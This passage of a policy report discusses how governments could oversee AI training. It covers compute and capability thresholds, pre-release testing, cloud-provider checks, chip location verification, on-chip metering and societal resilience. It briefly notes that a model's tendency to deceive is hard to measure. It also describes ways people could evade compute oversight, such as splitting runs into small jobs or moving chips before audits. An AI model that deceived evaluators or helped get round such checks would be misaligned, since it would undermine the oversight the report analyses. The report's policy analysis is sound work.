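Fixed capability thresholds avoid this problem, and the largest developers already use them voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthen security and restrict deployment when a model reaches certain abilities. It notes that these frameworks barely address who may obtain those abilities later.

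Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law should use measured ability as its trigger. A model's ability, unlike its training compute, is unknown before training, and dangerous behaviour may emerge during it. Researchers also disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings new duties.

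Independent testers would weaken that incentive, but they can't test every fine-tuned model, so they would still need a first filter such as compute or spending. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that regulators use such indirect measures more often than measured ability. The EU combines the two approaches by letting developers above its compute threshold argue that their models are less capable than the threshold implies.

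### Testing a model before its release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after it is published, so the last good time to test it is just before release. Testers would need to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and check whether safeguards such as data filtering still work afterwards.

A single test of this kind could reduce the risk from many small groups, since each starts from a model that someone else released. But the test can't cover fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet, so a model that seems safe with the methods of 2026 may be capable of more with those of 2028.

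President Trump ordered a voluntary US testing programme in June 2026, but it leaves out open models, for which testing before release matters most. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the programme applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art results on cybersecurity benchmarks. Companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Open models from Chinese developers are also exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Both reports date from August and rely on unnamed sources, and the government had not yet published the framework.

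The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because the owner of a closed model can still add safeguards or withdraw the model if testers miss a problem.

Its supporters have other reasons. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said open models had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times. That is a better argument against detailed binding rules than against voluntary tests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models improve security, while Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia publishes open models and Anthropic competes with them.

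Testing can also delay a release. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI held back its latest models while the government finished the framework.

A national test that only American developers take would also miss a large part of the market. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many competing models, so its customers may be unusually willing to try cheap ones. The EU's rules cover more models, because they require testing of any model with systemic risk on the EU market, including open ones.

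An open training network may not have a clear moment of release at all, since participants like Covenant-72B's already hold full copies.

### Checks by cloud and fine-tuning services

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates monitoring through cloud companies' usage records as possible today. It also describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

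Providers could also try to recognise training from its pattern of power, memory and network use. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 100,000 ordinary jobs, the provider would have 5,000 false alarms to investigate. Even a correct alarm would show only that someone was training a model, which is usually harmless.

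A customer can also split a training run into smaller jobs. The same study cites an analysis in which a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train the open model BLOOM, could appear to providers as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Customers can also move to a country with weaker rules or buy their own machines.

A hosted fine-tuning service such as Tinker is better placed to detect misuse. Besides searching the training data, it could test whether the tuned model answers requests that the original model refused. It could also watch for misuse when the customer runs the model through the service.

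The checks would have to be largely automatic, because human review could cost more than the training itself. An s1-sized job on the smallest model in the earlier price table costs $11, while half an hour of review by someone paid $40 an hour would cost $20. A customer who fails the checks can still download the base model and train it on a rented server, so the checks would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to manage their own training.

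American state laws don't require any of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers. Federal action, such as the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, has concentrated on China. Congress is also considering the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

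### Tracking chips

Authorities could also get information from the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying what their owners report, or enforcing rules, and rates how close each is to use. The table lists six.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit a site and examine its chips | Possible now |
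| Location checks by signal delay | Trusted servers time a chip's replies | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research |
| Proof of training | The developer saves snapshots of the run, and an inspector repeats parts of it | Needs research |
| Hardware off-switch | The chip stops unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval | A large run can't start until several parties sign for it | Speculative |

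Location checks are the most developed of the newer ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that such a system seemed feasible in software alone, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers.

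Researchers at CSET compared signal-delay checks with other ways to locate chips, such as video inspections and inventory software. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Only signal-delay checks and physical inspections met the team's standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. In all of the more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal-delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement because signal-delay checks have serious limitations.

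Location tracking is meant to catch smuggling, and a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. According to the article, it is also doubtful that real-time tracking is feasible at scale. A distributed training run could go unreported even if every chip were where its owner said it was.

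### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version of it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including signal checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected.

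The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. A few weeks later, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location-tracking software (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Tracking therefore seems feasible, at least where customers cooperate.

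Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland says the act would let exporters use either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory tools failed CSET's security standard. The act applies only to chips sent abroad, so it would provide no information about a run on chips inside the United States.

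### Metering compute on the chip

A meter on the chip would address training compute more directly. In one design, thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until an authority grants more. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100.

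The small size is encouraging, but nobody has built a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. That makes five and a half to eight years. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 in that time. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents already in use by late 2025 would also lack the new meters. (H100s do contain counters for operations, but Nvidia designed those for finding faults, and they are not secure against tampering.)

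Meters would work best for checking the reports of a company that mostly cooperates. Someone would still have to add up the readings from all the chips in one run, which is difficult if the chips have many owners. Determined owners would also try to tamper with the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that meters can still be useful if tampering costs more than compliance or leaves traces that inspectors can find.

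The political objection may be harder to overcome. A country that can remotely disable chips has power over every country that imports them, and the United States would hold most of that power. Detailed monitoring could also expose commercial secrets and private data.

### Preparing for models that spread

All these measures are hard to apply to a small group that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines. Kryś and colleagues, like other researchers including Helen Toner, call for more work on societal resilience, which means making society less vulnerable to harmful uses of AI.

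Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion about a world where dangerous abilities have spread widely. They argue that strict limits on who may possess capable models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close international cooperation. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, with help from frontier models. In Hyperdimensional, Ball goes further and says governments should assume by default that they don't control AI. He warns that trying to control it could drive development underground, as happened with the war on drugs.

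Defenders can prepare without detecting anyone, but they may have little time. In cybersecurity, the interval that Pilz and colleagues want defenders to use was only six to seven months in October 2026, judging by how far open models trailed closed ones. In that time, software companies would have to fix flaws and users would have to install the fixes.

The cost is also harder to assign than the cost of testing a model. Hospitals, utilities and software companies would have to pay for protection against models they didn't build, and no single regulator could tell when they had done enough.

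### What decentralised training could offer

Much of this oversight would burden people who pose no danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that lowering compute limits far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. The paper also warns that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could misuse the rules.

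Decentralised training may also have benefits. Kryś and colleagues suggest that models with many owners could keep a few companies or countries from gaining too much power. Contributors could also train a shared model on private conversations or vehicle data without sending the data to a central company. Countries could likewise train models together while keeping their data at home, and the resulting models might suit local needs better.

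The runs so far offer limited evidence for these benefits. Pluralis probably supplied more than half the computing power for its own run, and each Covenant-72B participant needed an expensive server. Covenant-72B didn't test private training, because its validator assigned the data. For now, fine-tuning an existing open model is a much cheaper way for a country or community to get a model that suits it.

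Some of the strongest claims come from organisations that promote decentralisation. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published in October 2026, draws on 36 interviews, nearly 30 working systems and standards, and three case studies written by the projects' own builders. It concludes that AI need not end up in a few hands, that alternatives can succeed without matching the frontier, and that most of them fall outside the safety debate about frontier systems. The interviewees build or study these alternatives, so they are likely to view them favourably. The report also finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training are still concentrated, although working alternatives exist elsewhere. This finding is more persuasive because it runs against the centre's interest.

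In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) also argue for less dependence on large data centres. Their company, Spheroid Labs, is developing a method in which each machine trains one block of a model towards its own target, so that consumer hardware could take part. Their best result was close to ordinary training, but it came from a small experiment on a single GPU.

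Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do. They take no side on whether it is good overall, but they think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and defences are good enough. By this standard, Covenant-72B added very little risk, since anyone could already download a stronger model.

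The table matches the measures to four cases. The small group in the last column fine-tunes a downloaded model.

| Measure | Frontier company | Well-funded modifier of an open model | Open training network | Small group with a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on large companies | Strong fit | Applies if the company or its owner spends enough | Organiser is probably too small | No effect |
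| Capability threshold | Strong fit, if outsiders do the testing | Applies if the tests include its specialty | Models so far are too weak to qualify | Nobody is likely to test the model |
| Testing before release | Useful, and essential for open models | Useful if it publishes the model | Difficult if participants already have copies | Helps only through tests of the original model |
| Cloud and fine-tuning checks | Little effect if it owns its data centres | Useful, because it is a large customer | Can identify contributors who rent servers | Can identify the customer, but may not reveal the purpose |
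| Chip location checks | Confirm where exported chips are | Same | Same for large contributors, if they can be identified | Little use |
| On-chip metering | Could confirm reported compute in several years | Same | Requires adding up many owners' readings | Too little compute to stand out |
| Preparing society | Gives defenders time before others catch up | Reduces harm from misuse | Reduces harm from misuse | Often the main protection |
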